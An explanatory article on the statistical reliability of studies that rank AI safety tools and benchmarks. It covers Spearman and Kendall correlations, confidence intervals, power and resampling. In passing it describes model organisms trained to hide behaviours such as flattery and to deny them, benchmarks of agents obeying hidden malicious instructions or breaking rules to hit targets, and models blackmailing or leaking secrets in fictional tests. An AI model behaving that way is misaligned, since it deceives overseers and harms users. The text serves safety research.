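# Statistical reliability of meta-evaluations that rank a few AI safety tools

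## What a meta-evaluation of safety tools measures

A meta-evaluation measures how well tools for building or checking AI systems work, whereas an ordinary evaluation measures how an AI system behaves. It usually ranks several tools or compares two rankings of them. The practice is well established in machine translation, where automatic metrics score the output of translation systems. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) defines meta-evaluation in that field as a comparison of metrics that uses the translation systems only as material. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) defines it more narrowly as a check on whether automatic scores correlate with human judgments.

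AI safety tools fall into four families. Researchers use interpretability methods to examine a model's internal workings and learn why it behaves as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main ones. A widely used example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate directions, each of which ideally matches one concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the metrics that researchers use to rank these autoencoders. Monitors scan a model's output, written reasoning or internal activity and flag behavior that a developer wants to catch. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares four monitors, all of them lie detectors.

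A red-teaming method rewords, disguises or repeats a harmful request to get a model to comply. Its usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge (a rule, a classifier or another language model) decides that the method succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such methods. A reward model gives a response a score that predicts how good people would find it, and developers train language models to earn high scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for reward models.

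### Two questions

Many meta-evaluations are designed to find the best tool. In *AuditBench*, for example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and was trained further not to confess it. An investigator agent, itself a language model, questioned each target model with the help of one tool and submitted ten guesses at the behaviour. A judge decided whether any guess was right. A tool's score is the share of its investigations that succeeded. The tools included prompting techniques and interpretability methods.

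Other studies test whether a benchmark's ranking agrees with a criterion, the outcome the benchmark score is supposed to predict. For most of its prompts, RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. Developers care about how the reward model performs in use, which takes more work to measure, so Malik and colleagues also measured performance in two uses: choosing the best of 16 candidate responses, and training a language model by reinforcement learning. If the rankings agree, developers can use the benchmark instead of these longer tests.

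The criterion can also be another benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ask whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could swap one agent-safety benchmark for another. They rank language models in order to test the benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) contains a smaller check of the same kind, with twelve models and four benchmarks.

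### The table of tools by settings

The data for both questions have the same structure. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) represents them as a matrix with one row for each system and one column for each input document. For safety tools, each row is a tool and each column is a setting, meaning one dataset, target model, hidden behaviour or configuration. Each cell is an average over test items (prompts, transcripts or questions) and over any repeated runs of each item.

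The table below uses invented figures for five tools tested in four settings. Each setting has 100 test items, and each tool is run five times on every item, so each cell is an average over 500 outputs. The last column gives each tool's score on a separate criterion.

| Tool | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Mean | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 61 |
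| B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 64 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 57 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 52 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 48 |

A researcher identifies the best tool by comparing the means, which here is A. The researcher tests the benchmark itself by correlating the mean column with the criterion column. That correlation uses only five pairs of numbers, however many outputs went into the means.

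### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated.

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on ranks instead of raw scores. For n tools without ties, it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

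where d is the difference between a tool's two ranks and the sum runs over all tools. Kendall's tau works on pairs of tools. A pair is concordant if both orderings put the same tool ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where the denominator is the total number of pairs.

In the invented table, the means give the order A, B, C, D, E and the criterion gives B, A, C, D, E, so the two orders differ only by a swap of neighbours. The rank differences are 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the ten pairs, only A and B are discordant, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Because the same disagreement gives different values of ρ and τ, a ρ from one paper is not directly comparable with a τ from another.

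Tau is easier to interpret because, without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, here 90%. Rho squares the rank differences, so it falls faster when a single tool moves a long way. If the criterion had put A last and left the others in order, rho would be 0 and tau would be 0.2. Neither coefficient depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so both would be the same whether B beat A on the criterion by three points or by thirty. When tools have equal scores, the researcher gives each the average of their ranks, computes rho from the full Pearson formula, and uses a variant of tau called tau-b.

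### Confidence interval, p-value and power

Tool A leads tool B by 0.05 on average. Readers will want to know how precisely the study measured that lead and whether chance could have produced it.

A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true value at a stated rate, such as 95%, over repeated studies. The rate describes the procedure because, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, any single interval either contains the true value or does not. They also warn against concluding that there is no difference because two intervals overlap, a common mistake with ranked bar charts. In their counterexample, the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet a test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03. A comparison of two tools should therefore use the interval for the difference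 between them.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the tested hypothesis (usually "no difference") and every other assumption of the analysis were true. It is not the probability that the tools are equally good. A small p-value can come from a real difference or from a false assumption, such as that the outputs are independent of one another or that nobody chose this analysis because its p-value was small. A large p-value does not show that the tools are equally good, because the same data may fit a large difference about as well.

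Power is the probability, before a study begins, that its test will detect a difference or correlation of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two studies of the same real effect each have 80% power, both reach significance only 64% of the time. In another 32% of cases only one does, and readers easily mistake this for a contradiction.

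### Many test items, few tools

The hypothetical study contains 10,000 outputs, including 2,000 from A and 2,000 from B. A researcher who treats the outputs as independent gets a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.08 for A's lead and a p-value of about 0.001, so the lead appears well established.

Five runs on one item should not be counted as five independent items, though. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, uses Hurlbert's term "pseudoreplication" for pooling repeated measurements as if they were independent. It also gives Kish's formula for the resulting loss of precision. If a cluster has m observations and any two of them correlate at r, the variance of the average is 1 + r(m − 1) times what it would be if they were independent. With five runs per item and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 500 outputs in a cell provide about as much information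 as 167 independent ones. The interval for A's lead widens to roughly 0 to 0.10, ignoring any precision gained by giving both tools the same items.

Even this wider interval covers only the four settings in the table. Choosing a tool for the next target model requires a claim about settings in general, and the study has only four observations to support one. A's lead over B in the four settings is 0.11, −0.05, 0.17 and −0.03. A t-test on these numbers gives an interval of −0.12 to 0.22 for the average lead, with a p-value of 0.42. If the true lead were 0.05 and settings varied as much as these do, a four-setting study would have about 10% power to detect it. Quadrupling the number of test items would narrow the interval by only about a tenth, because most of its width comes from differences between settings.

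The same reasoning applies to tools when the question is whether a benchmark predicts a criterion. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish an interval that holds the systems fixed, and so describes only those systems, from one that treats them as a sample and so extends to similar systems. More prompts strengthen the claim that "the benchmark ordered these five reward models almost correctly," which is limited to those five. The claim that "the benchmark predicts which reward models are useful" also covers models that nobody has built yet, and the evidence for it is only five data points. The usual corrections for clustering are unreliable with so few models. *GYROval* puts their customary minimum at about 50 clusters and states that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% have a true rate of 8% to 12%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model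 research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning a study around the number of independent units rather than the raw count of observations.

Recent studies vary a great deal in where their numbers are large and where they are small.

| Study | Tools or benchmarks under test | Settings, or models scored | Test items | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 13 auditing tool configurations | 56 target models with 14 hidden behaviours | 1 behaviour to identify per target model | 16 per tool and target model |
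| Malik and colleagues | 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection, 17 in training | 6 benchmark domains | 1,865 prompts | 1 choice among 16 responses per prompt in use |
| Cooney and colleagues | 4 lie detectors | 31 target models on one prompted testbed; 13 model organisms on three others | About 5,000 prompted samples; 100 to 190 questions for each other testbed | 3 of the 4 detectors retrained for each target model |
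| Nguyen and colleagues | 8 red-teaming methods | 3 target models | 50 harmful requests | 1 to 25 responses per request |
| Chanin | 6 metrics for sparse autoencoders | 35 synthetic-data autoencoders; 4 variants of one design on a real model | 2 to 113 datasets for each of four metrics | 5 reseeds of one fixed autoencoder; 3 training seeds per variant |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 agent-safety benchmarks | Up to 22 models, 18 of them common to three benchmarks | 44 to 571 per benchmark | 1 per model and benchmark |

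Some of these counts overstate the number of independent units. The design of Sheshadri and colleagues has 11,648 investigations (13 × 56 × 16), but the 56 target models are four versions each of 14 behaviours, all built from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The 13 model organisms of Cooney and colleagues represent seven types, on two closely related base models. Wang and colleagues use 22 models, including six from OpenAI, but these come from nine developers, and models from the same developer may well share training data and safety methods.

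## How much a rank correlation over a few tools can show

The invented benchmark above ordered five tools almost exactly as the criterion did, with ρ = 0.9. The strength of this evidence depends on how often two unrelated rankings of five tools would agree at least as closely. For a panel (the set of tools or models in a comparison) this small, a researcher can work that out by counting the possible orderings.

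### Counting the orderings

If a benchmark is unrelated to the criterion, every ordering of the tools is equally likely. The exact permutation p-value is the share of orderings that agree with the criterion at least as strongly as the observed one. Four tools have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings, and only one matches the criterion perfectly, so the one-sided p-value for perfect agreement is 1/24, or 0.042. A two-sided test also counts the fully reversed order, because a correlation of −1 is equally extreme, so its p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. A four-tool study therefore cannot reach the usual 5% level in a two-sided test, however many prompts it uses.

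Five tools can be ordered in 120 ways, so perfect agreement has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. No weaker agreement reaches the 0.05 level on a two-sided test. The ρ of 0.9 in the invented table comes from swapping one pair of neighbours, and four of the 120 orderings contain exactly one such swap. Adding the perfect match gives 5/120, or 0.042 one-sided and 0.083 two-sided. OnlineStatBook's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* works through the same case. Kendall's tau gives the same p-value here because the same five orderings are closest to the criterion on either measure. A researcher who committed in advance to testing only for positive agreement could report 0.042, but one who would also have found a negative correlation interesting should report 0.083.

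The correlation needed for statistical significance falls as the number of tools grows. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, a two-sided test at 5% needs a ρ of at least 0.886 with six tools, 0.786 with seven and 0.587 with twelve. Twelve tools can be ordered in 479 million ways, so researchers usually shuffle one ranking several thousand times instead of listing every ordering. Software can also look up the exact distribution. In an example from CRAN's *Spearman's Rank Correlation Test*, a manual page for the statistics language R, ten items with Σd² = 36 have an exact one-sided p-value of 0.0053, compared with 0.0058 from a standard approximation.

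All these p-values assume that the tools are unrelated. If three of seven tools are variants of one method, they will tend to be close together in both rankings, and strong correlations will arise by chance more often than they would with seven unrelated tools.

### A confidence interval for ρ

A p-value for zero correlation does not tell a developer how strongly the benchmark tracks the criterion. The standard interval comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, and Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, supply the constants that adapt it to Spearman's rho. The calculation has three steps:

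1. Transform the correlation with z = arctanh(ρ) = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). This stretches the scale near −1 and 1, where the sampling distribution of ρ is badly skewed, and makes it roughly normal.
2. Compute the standard error of z, which is √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)) for n tools.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, then convert both limits back with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh.

For ρ = 0.8 and seven tools, z is 1.099 and its standard error is √(1.32/4) = 0.574. The 95% confidence limits for z are −0.027 and 2.225, which convert to correlations of −0.03 and 0.98. For Kendall's tau, the standard error on the transformed scale is √(0.437/(n − 4)), which Bonett and Wright restrict to tau with an absolute value below 0.8.

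The table applies the method to larger panels. Its last column gives the smallest true correlation that a study would detect with 80% power, using the standard approximation tanh(2.80/√(n − 3)).

| Tools or models | Smallest ρ significant at 5%, two-sided | 95% interval around an observed ρ of 0.8 | Smallest true correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.786 | −0.03 to 0.98 | 0.89 |
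| 12 | 0.587 | 0.33 to 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 0.472 | 0.48 to 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.362 | 0.58 to 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 60 | 0.255 | 0.66 to 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 113 | about 0.185 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.26 |

With seven tools, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with almost anything from no relation to near-perfect agreement. With 18, the same correlation could still mean that the benchmark is a mediocre guide or an excellent one. The last row uses the number of reward models that Malik and colleagues scored in best-of-16 selection, and it is the only row where the interval is narrow enough to call the correlation strong without qualification.

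In the first row, a ρ of 0.8 would pass the exact test even though its interval includes zero. This happens because the interval formula uses a larger standard error when the observed correlation is larger, whereas the exact test assumes the true correlation is zero. A researcher with so few tools should take the p-value from the exact test and treat the interval as a rough range for the true correlation.

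The interval also depends on the assumption that the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, or one that would become normal after transformations that preserve the order of the scores. Bonett and Wright simulated such data 20,000 times per condition and found coverage close to 95% for correlations up to 0.9. However, their smallest sample had 20 observations, so we shouldn't expect the same accuracy with seven.

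Real scores often violate the assumption of normality, as Deutsch and colleagues found for the scores of most summarization metrics and human annotators. They split the systems and documents into halves, computed a 95% Fisher interval for the Pearson correlation on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. Even a perfectly accurate 95% interval would contain the estimate from an equally large second sample only about 83% of the time, because that estimate is noisy too. The intervals did so 72%, 87% and 85% of the time on three datasets, so only the 72% clearly indicates a fault in the interval.

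Outliers can do more harm. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis*, a neuroscience commentary, gives an example with 17 observations and a Pearson correlation of 0.49. The formula gives a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.79, while a bootstrap, which resamples the data, gives −0.19 to 0.87.

### A correlation that disappeared when the panel grew

Wang and colleagues tested whether agent-safety benchmarks can replace one another, and they describe how a small panel of language models misled them. The arithmetic is the same for ranking seven interpretability methods or seven monitors.

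One of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used is R-Judge, in which a model reads stored records of agents at work and judges whether each is unsafe. They used its specificity, the share of harmless records correctly identified as harmless. In another, AgentHarm, the model is asked to carry out harmful tasks and gets a higher safety score the less of them it completes. Over 18 models, the correlation between the two scores was +0.02. Over the first seven alone it was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks also raise false alarms about harmless activity.

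Chance alone could explain the early result, a ρ of −0.64 over seven models. Its exact two-sided p-value is 0.14, and its Fisher interval runs from −0.95 to 0.31, which includes the later estimate. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. That is close to the 27% expected by chance for two unrelated rankings of seven items.

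The estimate over 18 models is also imprecise. Wang and colleagues recomputed it eight times, leaving out one developer's models each time, and got values from −0.22 to +0.39. The Fisher interval is −0.45 to 0.48. The choice of R-Judge score mattered less for this comparison. Four scores gave correlations between −0.29 and +0.02 over the full panel, and the trade-off did not reappear with any of them.

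When Wang and colleagues resampled the items within each of these benchmarks, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.97 or more with the originals. The study had measured each model's position well but included too few models to establish how positions on one benchmark relate to positions on another, so more test items would not have helped.

In the same study, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell further, from 0.85 over the first nine models to 0.16 over 20. Unlike the supposed trade-off, the nine-model correlation would have easily passed a significance test, with a two-sided p-value below 0.01 and a Fisher interval of 0.31 to 0.98. Such drops are more common in small studies than one would expect from the p-value, for two reasons. First, the first nine models that a team tests are rarely a random sample of the models it wants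 to generalize about, and the formulas cannot correct for that. Second, small samples exaggerate the correlations they detect. With nine models, only a correlation of 0.70 or more is significant, so if the true value is 0.3, every significant positive estimate will be at least twice the true value.

A third correlation also changed when the panel grew from 21 to 40 models. Among the first 21, models with higher scores on knowledge tests engaged in more blackmail and leaking of secrets in fictional scenarios (ρ = −0.44 between knowledge and safe conduct). The correlation was −0.16 across all 40 models and +0.07 among the 19 new ones alone. It is still unclear whether the relation differs in the new models, because the interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78.

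The most extreme correlations in the study came from its smallest panels. Within single developers, the same correlation ranged from −1.00 for four Mistral models to +0.71 for five Anthropic models. Wang and colleagues rightly present these values as descriptions of the models studied, because even a correlation of −1.00 over four models has a p-value of 0.083, and none of the six developers' values would be significant at the 5% level.

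### What twelve models can support

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports an earlier comparison of twelve models on four benchmarks. These were AgentHarm; AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads; and ODCV-Bench, which measures how often an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. The paper measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 when four rankings are unrelated. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), and the paper concludes that the rankings are essentially unrelated.

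That conclusion is stronger than eleven models can support. W had to reach about 0.46 to be significant, which corresponds to an average pairwise ρ of about 0.28, so the result does count against strong agreement across all four benchmarks, but it doesn't settle whether individual pairs agree. InjecAgent could hardly have correlated with any other benchmark, because ten of the eleven models scored exactly 0.00 on it and the other scored 0.02, one successful attack in 50 attempts. The near-total tie shows that the benchmark was too easy for the panel, and it is little evidence about whether resistance to hidden instructions is related to other kinds of safety.

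The strongest pairwise result was a tau of −0.53 between unsafe behavior on AgentDojo and on ODCV-Bench, with a p-value of 0.016. This is not significant after the paper's correction for testing six pairs, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. The Fisher interval for this tau is −0.78 to −0.13, without adjusting for its selection as the strongest of six. The result could therefore reflect a real and fairly strong negative relation or chance.

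The study does establish the narrower point that AgentHarm and AgentDojo rank Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 in opposite orders. Grok 4.20 had the worst AgentHarm score of the models tested on it, with an interval of 0.60 to 0.84 for its rate of harmful completion, but the best AgentDojo score, with an interval of 0.34 to 0.46 for successful attacks. GPT-5.4 was among the best on AgentHarm, but every AgentDojo attack against it succeeded. The intervals depend on the number of test items, which was 50 on AgentHarm and 250 on AgentDojo, and they show the reversal without a correlation.

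Twelve models can also be enough to show agreement when it is very strong. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well language models predict the effects of changes inside companies, and compares its ranking with the models' predictions of real changes. The correlation over twelve models was 0.92, and a test with 10,000 random shuffles gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0002. The Fisher interval is 0.67 to 0.98, so weak agreement is unlikely.

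The permutation test treated each model's average score on the real changes as exact, so its small p-value does not account for the noise in those averages. Leaving out two changes at US banks lowered ρ to 0.73, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.93. The models in fourth to eighth place were within 0.2 points of one another, and a separate test of whether the twelve models differed at all on real changes gave a p-value of 0.07.

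### Extreme tools and a wide spread of quality

Correlations also depend on which tools a researcher includes. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed this for machine translation metrics in *Tangled up in BLEU*. They reanalysed results from the field's main annual competition, which typically had 10 to 15 systems per language pair and used Pearson's correlation between metric scores and human ratings.

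The English–German data had 22 systems, two of them far worse than the rest. A metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings over all 22 systems, but −0.01 without the two bad ones. It could separate the bad systems from the rest but could not rank the others, which the 0.92 alone did not show. The outliers also hid differences between metrics. Over all 22 systems, BLEU, the oldest and most widely used metric, had a correlation of 0.97 and the newer ESIM had 0.99. Without the outliers, the figures were 0.81 and 0.93.

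An outlier can also change the sign of a correlation. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, and its correlation over 12 systems was −0.77. Without that system, the correlation was 0.13.

Using ranks limits the effect of an extreme tool, since the worst tool can only be one place below the second worst, but in a small panel one place is a lot. Suppose six tools have unrelated rankings on the benchmark and the criterion, and a researcher adds a seventh that is last on both. The expected ρ rises from 0 to 3/(n + 1), where n includes the added tool, so it is 0.375 for n = 7. If five tools have unrelated rankings and two others take the bottom two places in the same order on both measures, the expected ρ is 0.64. In a panel of 18, a single tool that is last on both adds only 0.16. Grok 4.20 is a milder case in the twelve-model comparison. It was the least vulnerable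 model on AgentDojo and broke the most rules on ODCV-Bench, and leaving it out weakens the tau from −0.53 to about −0.44, calculated from the published scores.

A wide spread of quality has a similar effect even when no tool stands out. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) defines the reliability of a ranking as σ²/(σ² + σ²ₑ), where σ² is the variance of the true differences between the things being ranked and σ²ₑ is the variance of the noise. The correlation between measured and true scores is the square root of reliability. If true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points across a panel and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, reliability is 100/125 and the correlation is 0.89. Among strong tools whose true quality has a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same benchmark with the same noise has a reliability of 9/34 and a correlation of 0.51, an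 effect statisticians call restriction of range.

The invented table shows the same thing on a small scale. The benchmark and criterion rankings differ only in the order of A and B. ρ is 0.9 over all five tools, 0.8 without E, and 0.5 over just A, B and C. A developer choosing among the best tools gains little from knowing that the benchmark correctly ranked E last.

A low correlation among the best tools does not prove that a benchmark is bad at ranking strong tools. In the translation competition, several metrics' correlations with human ratings fell towards zero or below when the organizers kept only the best four systems, which suggested that metrics fail on high-quality translations. Mathur and colleagues checked this by calculating the correlation for every four consecutive systems in the quality ranking. On German–English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems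 ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Correlations varied as widely across other groups, with no consistent trend from weak systems to strong ones. Four systems of similar quality were too few to measure a correlation reliably.

To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues take the median of the human scores and compute the median absolute deviation, which is 1.483 times the median distance from that median. They drop any system whose human score is more than 2.5 of these deviations from the median. A few extreme scores affect the median and this deviation much less than they affect the mean and standard deviation. The rule uses only the human scores because a large disagreement between the metric and humans may be the metric's error, and dropping that system would hide it.

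The same procedure can be applied to a criterion for safety tools. It would keep all five tools in the invented table, because E is only 1.2 deviations below the median, so it does not correct for restricted range. A careful study would report the correlation with and without any outliers, and again for only the tools that a developer would seriously consider. Random-guess baselines are useful in a table of results, but including them in the correlation makes almost any benchmark look better.

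### Why a non-significant correlation is not evidence of no relation

Wang and colleagues also tested whether three safety scores predict success on ordinary customer-service tasks, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. None of the correlations was significant. For AgentHarm, the estimated correlation was −0.23, with an interval of −0.79 to +0.23 when they resampled whole developers. They describe the result as "not evidence of none", and their power calculation supports this. With 18 models, the smallest correlation they could detect with 80% power was 0.62, and their power to detect a true correlation of 0.4 was about 35%.

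A study like this would therefore find no significant correlation about 65% of the time if the real correlation were 0.4, and 95% of the time if there were none. A non-significant result is only about one and a half times as likely with no correlation as with a moderate one, so it is weak evidence about which is true.

The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks correlate with a criterion at 0.50 and 0.44 over the same 18 tools. Only the first passes the threshold of 0.472, so a paper could report that one benchmark predicts the criterion and the other does not. As with two tools' scores, the paper would need to test the difference between the correlations, and 0.06 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either correlation.

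To argue that a relation is negligible, a researcher has to name the smallest correlation that would matter and show that the whole confidence interval is closer to zero than that. With 18 models and an estimate of exactly zero, the interval is about −0.47 to 0.47. Ruling out correlations of 0.3 would take about 44 models, even if the estimate were again exactly zero.

A developer who wants to replace one benchmark with another, though, needs a correlation much higher than 0.3. If the developer requires at least 0.8, the interval of −0.45 to 0.48 for the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety rules out the substitution for models like those 18. The highest correlation after leaving out any one developer's models, +0.39, is also far too low. Wang and colleagues' data therefore show that one score is a poor substitute for the other, although they cannot show that the two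 are unrelated.

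## Whether to resample test items, tools or both

An interval for a correlation covers only the sources of chance included in its calculation. Resampling test items could not have shown that Wang and colleagues' correlation of −0.64 would disappear in a larger panel, because it keeps the same seven models. Before calculating an interval, a researcher has to decide which parts of the study are random, meaning that another study of the same question could have used different ones.

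Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, suggest using the wording of the result to decide whether a factor is fixed or random, before looking at the data. A factor is fixed if the result names a particular value of it, as "two-shot accuracy" does. It is random if the result names no value and any other value could have been used instead. They apply the rule to prompts and training seeds, but it works for tools too. Tools are fixed in a claim that tool A beats tool B, because the claim names them, and random in a claim that a benchmark predicts usefulness, because it names none.

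### Three ways to resample a table of scores

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the one in hand. It draws with replacement, so some observations appear several times in a new dataset and others not at all. Deutsch and colleagues adapted it to a pair of tables with the same layout. One holds an automatic metric's scores for N summarization systems on M documents, and the other holds human scores for the same summaries. Their fullest version, BOOT-BOTH, has five steps:

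1. Draw N systems from the N in the study, with replacement.
2. Draw M documents from the M in the study, also with replacement.
3. Fill two new tables with the scores of the drawn systems on the drawn documents, using the same draws for the metric and the humans.
4. Average each row, and correlate the two resulting columns of averages.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the correlations as the limits of a 95% interval.

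BOOT-INPUTS skips step 1 and keeps the original systems. BOOT-SYSTEMS skips step 2 and keeps the original documents. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) recommends 10,000 repetitions for routine use.

In a study of safety tools, the criterion often has its own test items. For example, the criterion may be how well a language model performs after training with each reward model. In that case, the researcher resamples the two sets of items separately but uses the same resampled set of tools for both tables.

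Deutsch and colleagues checked the three procedures with the same split-half test they used for the Fisher interval, with 1,000 random splits. The table shows how often the interval from one half contained the correlation in the other.

| Procedure | What the interval describes | 58 systems, 48 inputs | 16 systems, 100 inputs | 25 systems, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOOT-INPUTS | These systems on similar documents | 58% | 70% | 68% |
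| BOOT-SYSTEMS | Similar systems on these documents | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| BOOT-BOTH | Similar systems on similar documents | 82% | 98% | 94% |

On the dataset with 25 systems, a nominal 95% interval that accounted only for the choice of documents contained the new correlation 68% of the time. An interval that accounted only for the choice of systems contained it 80% of the time. The second interval did so more often because it was wider, which means the choice of systems contributed more variance than the choice of documents. If the errors were roughly normal, the second interval was about 1.3 times as wide as the first, and the variance from systems was about 1.7 times the variance from documents. Each half of the data contained 50 documents but only 12 or 13 systems, and many safety studies have even fewer tools relative to test items.

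The right target in this test is about 83%, because the second half is noisy too. Deutsch and colleagues instead use 95%, and recommend BOOT-BOTH because its results are closest to that. Measured against 83%, the BOOT-SYSTEMS intervals are slightly too narrow on all three datasets, and the BOOT-BOTH intervals are too wide on two of them.

Statistical theory also predicts that BOOT-BOTH will be somewhat too wide. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyzed the same procedure for the average of a table. With R rows and C columns, the true variance of the average is

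σ²ᵣ/R + σ²꜀/C + σ²ₑ/(RC),

where the three variances come from rows, columns and leftover noise. In a large table, resampling rows and columns together gets the first two terms about right but counts the noise term three times. Owen calls this "mildly conservative" and cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap can be exact for such data. Resampling individual cells as if they were independent is a much worse mistake. With 5 tools and 400 items, it divides the variance between tools by 2,000 instead of 5.

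When both factors are treated as random, even a respectable correlation can be very uncertain. ROUGE-2 scores a summary by the two-word sequences it shares with a human-written summary. On the dataset with 16 systems and 100 documents, the BOOT-BOTH interval for its Kendall's tau with human judgments runs from −0.09 to 0.84. Deutsch and colleagues calculate from this that ROUGE-2 might put 9% to 54% of pairs of systems in the wrong order. On a different dataset with 58 systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

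A paper should also say which factors its intervals hold fixed. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) is a good example. It computes its main intervals by resampling both the human raters and the scenes they rated, and labels another set as conditional on the images in the study.

### Testing whether one benchmark predicts better than another

When two benchmarks are compared on the same tools, an unusual sample of tools may raise or lower both benchmarks' correlations with the criterion together. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) accounts for this by computing the difference between two metrics on every bootstrap draw and reporting an interval for that difference. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, since more than thirty metrics can form several hundred pairs.

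Another method is a permutation test, which measures how large a difference would arise if the two benchmarks were interchangeable. The version in Deutsch and colleagues works as follows:

1. Standardize both benchmarks' scores so that they are on the same scale.
2. Compute the observed difference, which is the first benchmark's correlation with the criterion minus the second's.
3. Swap scores between the two benchmarks at random, each with a probability of one half, and compute the difference again.
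4. Repeat step 3 many times. The one-sided p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

Again, which scores to swap together depends on what is random. PERM-SYSTEMS swaps all of a system's scores together, PERM-INPUTS swaps all the scores on one document, and PERM-BOTH swaps every score separately. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) applied PERM-INPUTS to 21 metrics for English–German machine translation and found that 108 of the 210 pairs differed significantly on one measure of agreement with human raters, and 163 on another. Those results apply only to the 14 translation systems in that year's competition, so the same metrics might not do better on 14 others.

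Two safety benchmarks rarely share test items, so a researcher can usually swap only each tool's overall scores. Five tools allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of swaps, so the one-sided p-value can't be below 1/32 (0.031) and the two-sided p-value can't be below 2/32 (0.063).

To measure the power of these tests, Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE-1, a metric that counts shared single words, with a deliberately weakened version that used only a random fraction of each summary's words. Over 1,000 trials, they counted how often each test identified the full version as better. On the 16-system dataset, PERM-BOTH had the most power. A bootstrap test that resampled both factors had almost no power at the level of whole systems. The same was true of Williams' test, a formula that was then standard in machine translation.

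Williams' test uses the three correlations among the two metrics and the criterion, and assumes normally distributed scores. Its power depends on how strong the correlations are. In German–English translation in 2019, where the metrics' average correlation with human ratings was 0.9, the test found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues lowered the average correlation to 0.6, about the value for ROUGE-1 in their simulation, only 3 remained. So if two benchmarks have moderate correlations, a non-significant Williams' test is almost no evidence that they are equally good.

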